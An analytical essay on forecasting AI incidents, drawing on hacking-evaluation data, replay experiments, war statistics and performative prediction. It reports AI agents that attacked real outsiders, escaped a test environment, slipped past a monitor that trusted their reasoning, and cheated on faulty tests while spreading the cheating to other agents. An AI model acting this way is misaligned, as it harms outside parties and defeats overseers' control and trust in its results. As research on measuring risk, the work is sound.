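Part of the gap comes from differences in the conditions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake, while AISI provided it deliberately. All of AISI's runs therefore had the access that an incident requires. Anthropic's first review covered runs in which the company believed Claude *could* have reached the internet, and many of those probably had no working connection or had a task the model could finish as intended. If only 73 of the 141,006 runs had both an open connection and a task the model couldn't finish as intended,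 the rate under those conditions would equal AISI's.

The rest comes from how each organisation chose the runs to count. AISI counted the 122 runs of the evaluation in which an alarm went off. If it had also counted 10,000 quiet runs from other evaluations, its rate would have been 0.1%. Anthropic chose its runs before it knew which contained an attack, so its rate doesn't have this bias. That rate may still be too low, because the search that produced it missed some records.

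After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It found the same seven runs and nothing else as serious. The company also built a simulation to provoke the behaviour, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in most of the simulated runs.

| What the rate covers | Affected | Rate |
|---|---|---|
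| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation | 123 of 150 | 82% |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's evaluation | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| All models in AISI's evaluation | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| Anthropic's first review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 of 481 million | 0.0000015% |

Someone could quote any of these as "the rate at which AI agents attack outsiders", but none means much without a description of the conditions and the exposure (the runs in which an attack could have happened).

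The rates are also less certain than the counts suggest, because the runs may not have been independent. If AISI's ten runs had gone wrong independently, the true rate under those conditions would probably lie between 4% and 15%. But AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent. An agent also left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If the ten runs had only two independent starting points, the highest plausible rate would be about 30 times the lowest, instead of about four times.

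Anthropic's figures have the same weakness. If the six runs were independent, they would imply a rate between 1.6 and 9.3 per 100,000, but if they are counted as three independent incidents, the range is 0.4 to 6.2.

The clustering at OpenAI was extreme. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part between 7 and 13 July. A forecaster could count this as 1,200 events or as one. Conflict researchers face a similar choice, and they don't count every battle in a war as a new outbreak.

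The average rate may be the wrong number for a warning system. AISI's 8% combines runs where an earlier agent had already left something useful behind and runs where none had. The risk was probably well below 8% before the first agent misbehaved and well above it afterwards. An operator who sees an agent misbehave should assume that the next run is more dangerous, much as a forecaster does after the first deaths in a previously peaceful country.

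### The claim that a formula can predict it

Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reported that two physicists at George Washington University, Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, had found a formula that predicts when a chatbot will switch from helpful to harmful answers. Their study came out in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October 2026. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo 2026), a February preprint that appears to be an earlier version of the study, derives the formula and tests it.

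A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The dot product of two vectors (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results) measures how strongly one piece of text pulls towards another. Let A be a question about the shape of the Earth, B the good answer, "round", and D the bad answer, "flat". The number of good outputs before the model tips to a bad one is then

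n* = [(A·B − A·D) × e^(A·B/T)] / [(B·D − B·B) × e^(B·B/T)]

rounded up, where T is a constant that depends on the model's design. The top is positive if the question pulls more towards the good answer than the bad one. The bottom is positive if good answers pull towards the bad answer more than towards further good ones. When both are positive, the model produces n* good outputs and then tips. If only the top is negative, it tips at once. If the bottom is negative, the good answers can continue indefinitely.

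In a longer conversation, every earlier statement adds a term to the numerator, which can hasten or delay the tipping point. Johnson and Huo give an example with two extra statements. With their numbers and T set to 1, the model tips after one good output if those statements lean towards the bad answer, and after four if they lean the other way.

They tested the formula on six small models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters, which can run on a modest phone. The formula was right in 16 of 18 combinations of model and prompt. Always predicting that the model would tip at once would have been right in 13. An advantage of three cases is thin evidence, since chance alone could produce it at least one time in eight. Both errors involved negation. The formula treated sentences like "The Earth is not flat" as bad because they contain the language of the bad answer.

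The evidence has since improved. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) compares the theory with models of up to 12 billion parameters and reports good agreement without adjusting the theory to each model. Johnson and Huo could not calculate the vectors for ChatGPT-4o, a much larger model, so they could only argue that their theory fits an outside study in which 53% of 1,200 responses to risky prompts contained harmful content.

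The formula may well describe something real about how chatbots drift within a conversation, and a warning that takes little computation could be valuable on a phone with no internet connection. It is much less likely to have helped last summer. The preprint measures text that a model produces in answer to prompts, and someone has to specify in advance what good and bad text look like. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to attack, and the same action is acceptable against a simulated company but harmful against a real one. That difference may not appear in the agent's words.

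When Mythos 5 released harmful code on the public internet, its written reasoning treated 72% of the results it received as simulated. When Anthropic showed the same results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, they classified 79% as coming from real systems. One of Anthropic's own monitors would probably have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A formula that compares good and bad text could easily miss it for the same reason.

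### What reruns can settle

Historians cannot rerun the events of December 2010, but Anthropic could restart its agents from the middle of an incident as often as it liked, and the reruns changed its view of what had happened.

In July Anthropic took some comfort from the behaviour of its newest model, an internal research prototype. The model had broken into an outside system but stopped after identifying the system as a real company's. In September Anthropic replayed the incident from that point, letting the model take up to ten more actions each time. It stopped in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original outcome had been lucky.

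It's unclear what would have happened over a longer period. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions and a 90% chance within about 400. But if a model that carries on once is likely to carry on again, it might never stop. Longer replays could test this.

Anthropic also changed one detail at a time to find out what had made the model stop.

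| Change to the replay | Model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Details of the company look fake | 0% |
| Model's reasoning begins by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Model's reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Model's reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | 100% |

Replays can separate a trigger from a condition in the same way. The prototype had gone looking for other targets after its assigned machine shut down. When Anthropic replayed the shutdown but gave the model a permitted way to abandon the task, the model abandoned it every time within four turns, so the same trigger was harmless once that condition changed. In the January incident, the model had tried to give up eight times, but a configuration fault prevented it from ending the task.

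After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model has the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. If test conditions can change the rate that much, they could account for much of the gap between Anthropic's rate and AISI's.

Some conditions affect the model less than an operator might hope. A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Extra evidence that the internet was real made the model far more likely to say it was real, but it continued about as often. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live public system stopped it from following its original plan.

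Researchers could use the same method to test whether triggers are interchangeable. They could run a sealed simulation 200 times with the similarly named company and 200 times without it, resetting everything between runs so that no agent could find what an earlier one had left. If about as many agents attacked some other outsider when the company was absent, the shared name made little difference. If the rate fell from 30% to 15%, the name accounted for half the attacks, and 200 runs of each version would be enough to detect that drop.

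In a simulated rerun, unlike in history, the model may realise that the events aren't real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, two of Anthropic's newer models, did something severely harmful in about a third of the company's simulated tests, but only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. They might behave better on the real internet. Another problem is that when a replay starts in the middle of an incident, the model may simply continue what it was already doing.

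Even perfect reruns would supply only one of the two numbers a forecast needs, the rate at which agents attack outsiders under certain conditions. If that rate were 20%, a company should expect 20 attacks a year when those conditions occur in 100 of its million annual runs, but only one when they occur in five. The company has to get the number of such runs from its own records, and before July 2026 Anthropic would have said that none of these tests had an open connection to the internet.

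## What small incidents say about very large ones

Even if a company knew how often its agents would attack outsiders, it wouldn't know how much damage the worst attack would do. Most recorded AI incidents have been minor, so a forecaster would have to estimate the risk of a very large one from the sizes of small ones. Conflict researchers have tried this with wars since the 1940s.

### How quickly large events become rare

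Human heights have a thin tail. The average American is about 1.7 metres tall, and the tallest man on record reached 2.72 metres. Wars have a heavy tail, so a few of them are thousands of times larger than a typical one and account for much of the total harm. The usual formula for a heavy tail is the power law:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a)

Here X is the size of an event, m is the smallest size the formula applies to, and the exponent a sets how quickly larger events become rare. If a is 1, an event ten times as large is ten times as rare. If a is 0.5, it is only about three times as rare.

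Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with today's average. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured a few hundred people would probably not know that giants existed.

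When a is 1 or less, the average is infinite, so the average of the recorded events tends to keep rising as the record gets longer. This happens because eventually an event occurs that outweighs most of what came before.

### Two centuries of wars

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson collected data on deadly quarrels of every size, from murders to world wars, and found that the sizes of wars follow a power law. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* explains that if one formula covers both ordinary and catastrophic wars, there is no fundamental statistical difference between them, so the ordinary ones contain information about the catastrophic ones.

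But Richardson needed two power laws to cover all his data. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) gives his exponents as about 2.4 for events with up to 1,000 deaths and 1.5 for larger ones. These are exponents of the density, which equal a + 1, so a was about 1.4 for the smaller events and 0.5 for the larger ones.

The difference matters when extrapolating from small events. With an exponent of 0.5, about one in 32 events that kill at least 1,000 people will kill at least a million. A researcher who had studied only the smaller quarrels and assumed that the exponent stayed at 1.4 would have estimated one in 16,000.

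Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, the largest of which was the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths. He estimated the exponent a at about 0.53, but only for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, because the smaller ones did not quite fit a power law. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since AD 1, including civil wars and mass killings by dictatorships. Its estimate for conflicts with more than 25,000 casualties implies an exponent of about 0.67.

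Both exponents are below 1, which would make the average war infinitely deadly. Cirillo and Taleb point out that no war can kill more than everyone alive, so the true average must be finite. To estimate it, they transform each death toll y into

φ(y) = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

where L is the smallest toll they consider and H is the world's population. This hardly changes most tolls, but it stretches those near H towards infinity. They can then fit an unbounded distribution to the transformed tolls and convert the result back.

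With past tolls scaled up to today's population, conflicts above 145,000 casualties kill an estimated average of about 37 million people, compared with 18 million in the historical record. Much of the difference comes from wars larger than any that has happened, so the higher estimate depends on the power law continuing to hold at those sizes.

Clauset puts the chance of another war as large as the Second World War at 43% per century. This forecast rests heavily on one war, since a simple count of wars that large gives nearly the same answer. One of his 95 wars was that large, and a new war began every 1.91 years on average, so a century would contain about 52 wars. The chance that at least one of them would be as large is 1 − (94/95)^52, or 42%.

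### Whether large wars have become less likely

There has been no war on that scale since 1945, and researchers disagree about whether this "long peace" shows that the underlying risk has changed. Clauset simulated many histories in which the risk never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as long and peaceful as 1940–2003. He estimates that the pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years to be convincing evidence of a change. Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts with at least five million casualties were 93 years apart on average, so a few decades without one are weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

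Other researchers have looked for a date when the distribution changed. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, found that 1950 was the most likely date. According to *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026), the later wars had a lower median death toll and a less heavy tail. Fagan and colleagues found changes around 1910 and 1950, which bracket the world wars, and possible changes in the 1830s and in 1994.

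The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, analysed 570 wars and found no convincing decline in deaths per war. When he divided deaths by the world's population, he found a likely decline starting in 1947. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes population growth in Canada would make a war in Yemen more deadly.

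Forecasters of AI incidents have a similar choice between total harm and harm per run. Harm per run matters to someone deciding whether to use an agent, but a government preparing for disasters needs the total.

The other difficulty is the small number of large wars. *Hemoclysm Working Paper* notes that battle deaths could have fallen after 1945 even if the underlying heavy-tailed process had not changed. But with so little data, a test could easily miss a real improvement. Clauset accepts that the risk may have changed, though not dramatically.

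### How a small war becomes a large one

A war can become large because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time or escalates. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied yearly deaths in 299 civil wars and 22 wars involving other states or territories between 1946 and 2008. They divided each year's deaths by the previous year's.

In each additional year of war, there was about a 10% risk that annual deaths would roughly double, and a 1% risk that they would rise tenfold or more. Annual deaths were about as likely to fall as to rise. A war that lasts ten more years therefore has about a 10% chance of at least one tenfold jump.

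The model simulated each civil war by drawing its duration, first-year deaths and a series of yearly changes from the historical record. The simulated wars closely matched real ones in size. Without escalation, the model produced too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths.

They then forecast hypothetical civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria. Most of the simulated death tolls for each country fell between 1,000 and 1,000,000. This range is too wide for most planning, and the researchers say narrowing it would require a better understanding of what makes particular wars escalate. Their model also can't explain why some wars start much more violently than others, and yearly data don't show escalation within weeks.

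Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to calm down, possibly because the rebels ran short of people or money. Large wars between states showed no such tendency, which helps explain why the largest wars are between states.

AI incidents may also grow by multiplying. In July 2026, the messages among OpenAI's agents eventually involved about 1,200 agents. If such growth is common, an incident's size in its first hour is a poor guide to its final size. A forecaster would need to know what could slow the growth, such as a limit on computing power or an operator who can quickly shut down every agent.

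### What 25 incidents can tell a forecaster

Suppose 25 AI incidents have each caused at least $100,000 of damage, and their sizes fit a power law. The standard estimate of the exponent is

a = n / Σ ln(x_i/m)

where n is the number of incidents, x_i is the damage from each one and m is $100,000. Say the result is 0.75. The standard error is roughly a/√n, or 0.15, so a range of two standard errors either side runs from 0.45 to 1.05.

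The forecaster wants to know the chance that an incident will cause more than $1 billion of damage. This is the threshold for property damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk, and it is 10,000 times the minimum used here. The last column assumes 100 incidents a year above the minimum.

| Exponent | Chance that an incident exceeds $1 billion | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.006% | Once in 160 years |
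| 0.75 | 0.1% | Once in 10 years |
| 0.45 | 1.6% | 1.6 times a year |

The highest chance is 250 times the lowest. A government might reasonably ignore the first risk, but the last would be an emergency.

Even this range is too narrow, because it assumes that the incidents are independent and that the power law holds all the way up to $1 billion. The largest of 25 such incidents would typically cause about $10 million of damage, so the forecaster is extrapolating to events 100 times larger than any on record. The range from $100,000 to $1 billion is 10,000-fold, and Richardson's exponent changed within a smaller range than that. Most forecasters could not make this calculation anyway, because incident databases don't consistently record losses.

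### Borrowing a distribution from another field

One way to deal with the lack of data is to borrow it. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes starting with a "lookalike", a similar process whose failures people have already measured. For a warehouse robot controlled by AI, this might be an older kind of automated picking machine. The forecaster then adds a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure:

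F(t) = (1 − ε) × F_lookalike(t) + ε × F_Z(t)

F(t) is the probability that the loss or delay is no greater than t, and Z is a heavy-tailed distribution of extreme failures. Experts first choose ε and the shape of Z, then revise them as data come in.

Perrier demonstrates the method with an imaginary business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. The table compares the business without AI and with AI in all three stages, using an arbitrary scale of cost or delay.

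| | No AI | AI in every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 13.0 | 11.8 |
| Chance of exceeding 30 | 17% | 5% |
| Level that the worst 5% of outcomes exceed | 42.8 | 30.6 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 50.5 | 63.1 |

The last row shows that bad outcomes became rarer but the worst became much worse. A manager who looked only at the first three rows would conclude that AI had made the business safer. In a second version, which modelled failures as moves between operating states, using AI in every stage was worse on all four measures.

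These results illustrate how better everyday performance can hide a heavy tail, but they aren't evidence that AI has this effect, because Perrier chose the numbers. Some of the choices are also odd. In the forecasting stage, for example, the supposedly extreme errors are smaller on average than the ordinary ones.

The mixture also doesn't reduce the main uncertainty, which is about the largest losses. The probability of a loss far larger than the lookalike can cause is ε times the chance that Z is that large. If ε is 2%, a company that observes 1,000 runs will see about 20 extreme failures. That gives a rough estimate of ε, but the company would know less about the exponent than the forecaster with 25 incidents. Even thousands of ordinary runs can improve the estimate of everyday losses and hardly change the estimate of the worst ones.

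### When one failure leads to another

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing. On average, ten will fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than 30 fail is less than one in a million. If instead all the agents run the same model, and there is a 1% chance of a flaw that makes every copy fail, the average is still ten, but the chance that all 1,000 fail is 1%.

Failures can also spread. If each failure causes R others on average, and R is less than 1, a single initial failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R) failures. The total is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. Once R exceeds 1, one failure can spread through most of a network, so a small change in how agents influence each other can greatly affect the size of the worst incident.

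*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads among AI agents. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong. An agent could pass that test only by breaking its instructions, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it.

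When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two programming problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%.

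Copying does not explain all of the cheating. In that first round, 11% of agents cheated, or about 21 per network, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. Failures may therefore cluster partly because agents face the same problem and partly because they copy each other.

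On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though the networks again contained a planted cheater. An average over the two problems would be a poor forecast for either. Linked failures produce a heavy tail in this way because the same first failure may lead to nothing in one network and spread through much of another.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. A company that counted only accepted work might think it had contained the problem.

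The results may not apply to every system. All the tasks involved programming, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and the networks used only one model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. Cheating might therefore spread less in networks that mix models, though Vaid didn't test this.

Similar cases have occurred outside his experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how a shared library spread false mathematical proofs among a group of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about the OpenAI incident. Agents would probably not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they corrupted each other.

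Risk models can include such links, but the choice of method matters. Perrier joins the three stages of the delivery business with a Gaussian copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one. This copula treats the most extreme failures as almost independent even when ordinary failures are correlated, so it could miss the case planners fear most, in which everything fails at once.

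### Planning without a fitted tail

A sceptic could object that this reasoning assumes its conclusion. No AI disaster has killed millions of people, so nobody can fit a curve to such events, and a forecaster who assumes a heavy tail will find a risk of catastrophe. Even for wars, with two centuries of good data, researchers disagree about whether the tail has changed.

The objection is a good reason to distrust any single probability of an AI catastrophe. But leaving out the tail is also an assumption, because it sets ε to zero. Some planning doesn't need a fitted tail.

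In a stress scenario, planners assume that a failure has happened and work out how much damage it could do. Suppose 1,000 AI agents at a bank share a flaw, each can transfer $10,000 an hour, and staff would take ten hours to stop them. The bank could lose $100 million. Stopping the agents within an hour would cut the loss to $10 million, and the bank can work this out without knowing how likely the failure is.

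A firm limit on losses also makes the remaining uncertainty less important. If the maximum loss is c times the minimum, the expected loss per incident under a power law is

m × [1 + (c^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a)]

The table applies this to the earlier example, with its minimum loss of $100,000.

| Exponent | Expected loss with a $1 billion limit | Expected loss with a $10 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | $0.8 million | $0.5 million |
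| 0.75 | $3.7 million | $1.0 million |
| 0.45 | $28.7 million | $2.2 million |

The largest estimate is 34 times the smallest with the higher limit and about four times the smallest with the lower one, even though the forecaster knows no more about the exponent in the second case.

The limit has to cover the whole incident. If it applies to each agent separately, 100 agents with the same flaw could still lose $1 billion. Limits can also fail. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to contain them. A stress scenario also doesn't tell planners how much it is worth spending on prevention. For human extinction, the upper bound is the entire population, which doesn't help them decide.

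### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful addition to incident reports would be the size of the harm in a common unit, such as dollars lost, people injured or hours without a service. Companies would have to report every incident above a fixed size, because a database with all the large incidents but only some of the small ones would make the tail look heavier than it is. More incidents would narrow the range for the earlier estimate of 0.75 as follows.

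| Independent incidents | Range for the chance of exceeding 10,000 times the minimum | Highest estimate divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.006% to 1.6% | 250 |
| 100 | 0.025% to 0.4% | 16 |
| 400 | 0.05% to 0.2% | 4 |

Reports should also track how each incident grew. With hourly figures for damage and the number of agents involved, researchers could build an escalation model like the one for wars without relying on yearly totals. They could then see whether large AI incidents tend to slow down, as large civil wars do, or keep growing.

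To measure dependence, investigators need to record which agents shared a model, memory or message channel, and which had seen another agent misbehave before doing so themselves. Developers could also run the same simulated network hundreds of times, with and without a shared channel, and publish the size of every outbreak. The average size alone would not distinguish a network in which a few agents always fail from one in which nearly all of them occasionally fail together.

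Without this information, a large database could give false confidence. If 400 reports came from only 40 independent failures, each repeated ten times with about the same damage, the highest estimate would be about 80 times the lowest instead of four times.

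## What happens when a warning changes the outcome

Even a complete record of AI incidents would leave out the ones people prevented by acting on a warning. Suppose engineers are warned that a dam is about to fail, so they lower the water and the dam holds. This doesn't show that the warning was right, because the dam would also have held if the warning had been wrong.

The same problem affects a whole series of forecasts. Suppose an early-warning system issues ten warnings, each giving a 40% chance of a serious incident. If the forecasts are accurate and nobody acts, there should be about four incidents. If the authorities act on all ten warnings and remove three quarters of the risk, each chance falls to 10%, and they should expect one incident.

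An auditor who saw only the forecasts and the outcomes would probably conclude that the system overestimates the risk. The chance of at most one incident in the ten cases is 74%, but it would be less than 5% if nobody had acted. The table compares the system's expected Brier score (lower is better) with the scores of two rivals.

| Forecast in every case | Nobody acts | The authorities act |
|---|---|---|
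| 40% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The accurate system scores best if nobody acts on its warnings, but worst if the authorities do, below a system that never warns of anything.

But bad forecasters can use the same argument as an excuse. If the true risk had been 10% and the authorities had done nothing, ten warnings of a 40% risk would probably have produced the same record. The forecaster could then falsely claim that the warnings had prevented three disasters.

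### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

Researchers call the study of forecasts that affect their own outcomes performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so make itself wrong. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the forecaster allows for people's reaction to it.

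Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the risk after people have responded to it. The forecast is in equilibrium if

p = R(p)

An equilibrium is a forecast that is still right after everyone has reacted to it. Suppose that in the earlier example the authorities do more as the forecast rises, so that R(p) = 0.4 − 0.75p. A forecast of 0% leads to a risk of 40%, and a forecast of 40% leads to a risk of 10%. The equilibrium is about 23%.

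A team might reach this number by accident if it retrains its model on the outcomes without recording what the authorities did. The model will learn from the first round that the risk is 10%. The authorities then relax, and the risk rises to 33%. The next forecasts are 33%, 16%, 28% and 19%, gradually approaching 23%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general theorem that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining converges as long as the data don't respond too strongly to the model.

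Sometimes there is no equilibrium. Suppose the risk is 40% if the authorities do nothing, but they cut it to 10% if the forecast is 25% or higher. Any forecast below 25% is then too low, and any forecast of 25% or more is too high, so no forecast can be right. Emergency plans with a fixed threshold for action can create this problem.

Even when an equilibrium exists, it may not be the most useful forecast. If the system publishes 23%, it is perfectly calibrated and the risk is 23%, whereas publishing 40% looks badly wrong but lowers the risk to 10%. A team rewarded only for calibration would publish 23%, even though the risk would be more than twice as high. But if a team inflated its forecasts to frighten people into acting, people would eventually lose trust in it and respond less.

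### Warnings that cause the harm

A self-defeating warning prompts action that prevents the event it predicted, while a self-fulfilling warning makes the event more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give everyday examples of both. Drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it with traffic. When a video site predicts that someone will like a video, it shows the video prominently, which makes that person more likely to watch it.

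When a forecast is self-fulfilling, more than one forecast can be accurate for the same event. If a newspaper puts the chance of a bank run at 5%, depositors may stay calm and the chance may remain 5%. If it says 90%, depositors may become worried enough to make a run 90% likely. Either forecast would look well calibrated, so a newspaper that always published the higher one would never learn that the lower one could also have been accurate.

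Some warnings can both prevent harm and cause it. When people learn that a program has a serious flaw, defenders try to fix it and attackers try to exploit it, so the result depends on who succeeds first.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced this problem with its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 7 April, reported that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that was 27 years old and some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences could be severe.

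Anthropic restricted the model to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

The warning and the response came in the same announcement, so nobody could observe the risk without the response. Anthropic also gave no probability or deadline for the harm it feared, so the warning could not be scored for accuracy. By 20 May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described the early fears as "looking overstated".

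Those quiet weeks were weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Suppose someone began with even odds that the danger was real. They thought that, with the defences in place, a quiet start was 90% likely if the danger was real and 95% likely if it was exaggerated. The quiet start should then lower their estimate of the chance that the danger was real from 50% to 49%. Without defences, a quiet start might have been only 20% likely if the danger was real, and the same weeks would have lowered the estimate to 17%.

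The jump in the model's abilities is easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well models exploit known flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

The improvement in *finding* flaws was less clear. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws published was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were searching much harder, partly with credits from Anthropic, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw.

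If the earlier trend had continued, other models would have matched Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws by about November 2026. Restricting access could therefore give defenders more time but not remove the danger. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) wrote in June that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from attackers.

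### What could show that the warning prevented harm

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. According to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was withholding the details people needed to check its claims, which he called "a big problem".

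The later figures are hard to reconcile. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list about five months after the launch. His report, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), states that Anthropic had 26,153 findings but marked only 202 as fixed, while its dashboard showed 421. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the listed flaws before Anthropic reported them, so not every fix resulted from the project. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

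These figures give little information about what Anthropic's partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing the model.

The number of fixes also doesn't show how many attacks they prevented. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, compared with about 1.4% of all flaws. The number of published flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, but the number of exploited flaws rose 10%.

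Garrity concludes that the danger has been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. But the number of exploited flaws could also be low because defenders patched quickly or because attackers did not yet have models as good as Mythos Preview. More than half of the period studied came before Anthropic's warning, and Garrity notes that attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication. With only 14 cases, the true exploitation rate for AI-found flaws could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

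The number of published flaws is no better as a measure of danger, because it rises when defenders search harder. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by major organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. A forecaster who treated that number as a sign of danger would have issued a new warning because people were acting on the previous one.

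A more useful record would give the dates on which defenders found each flaw, fixed it and first saw attackers try to use it. VulnCheck already runs "canaries", real machines it leaves vulnerable to watch for attacks. If attackers often used a flaw against the canaries after most other operators had fixed it, the fix probably prevented some break-ins. The number would be hard to estimate, because publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was.

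Anthropic's backlog could help with that. More than 23,000 of its findings had not reached the public list when Garrity checked. If attackers began using some of them before anyone published a fix, Anthropic could estimate how often attackers discover such flaws on their own. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how many attacks would have happened if Anthropic had disclosed nothing.

### When the response causes the disruption

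In October 2026 AI agents helped find serious flaws in PHP, which runs about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* that OpenAI and its partners had spent two months on the problem. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, and the FBI advised operators who couldn't install them immediately to take their sites offline. Some Finnish government websites were unavailable that day.

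OpenAI said that AI appeared to have found the flaws before any attackers did, but attackers began trying to exploit them before the fixes were ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out. The announcement may have helped some attackers while protecting everyone who updated quickly. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* suggests that the worst did not happen, which could mean that the response worked or that the danger was smaller than it looked.

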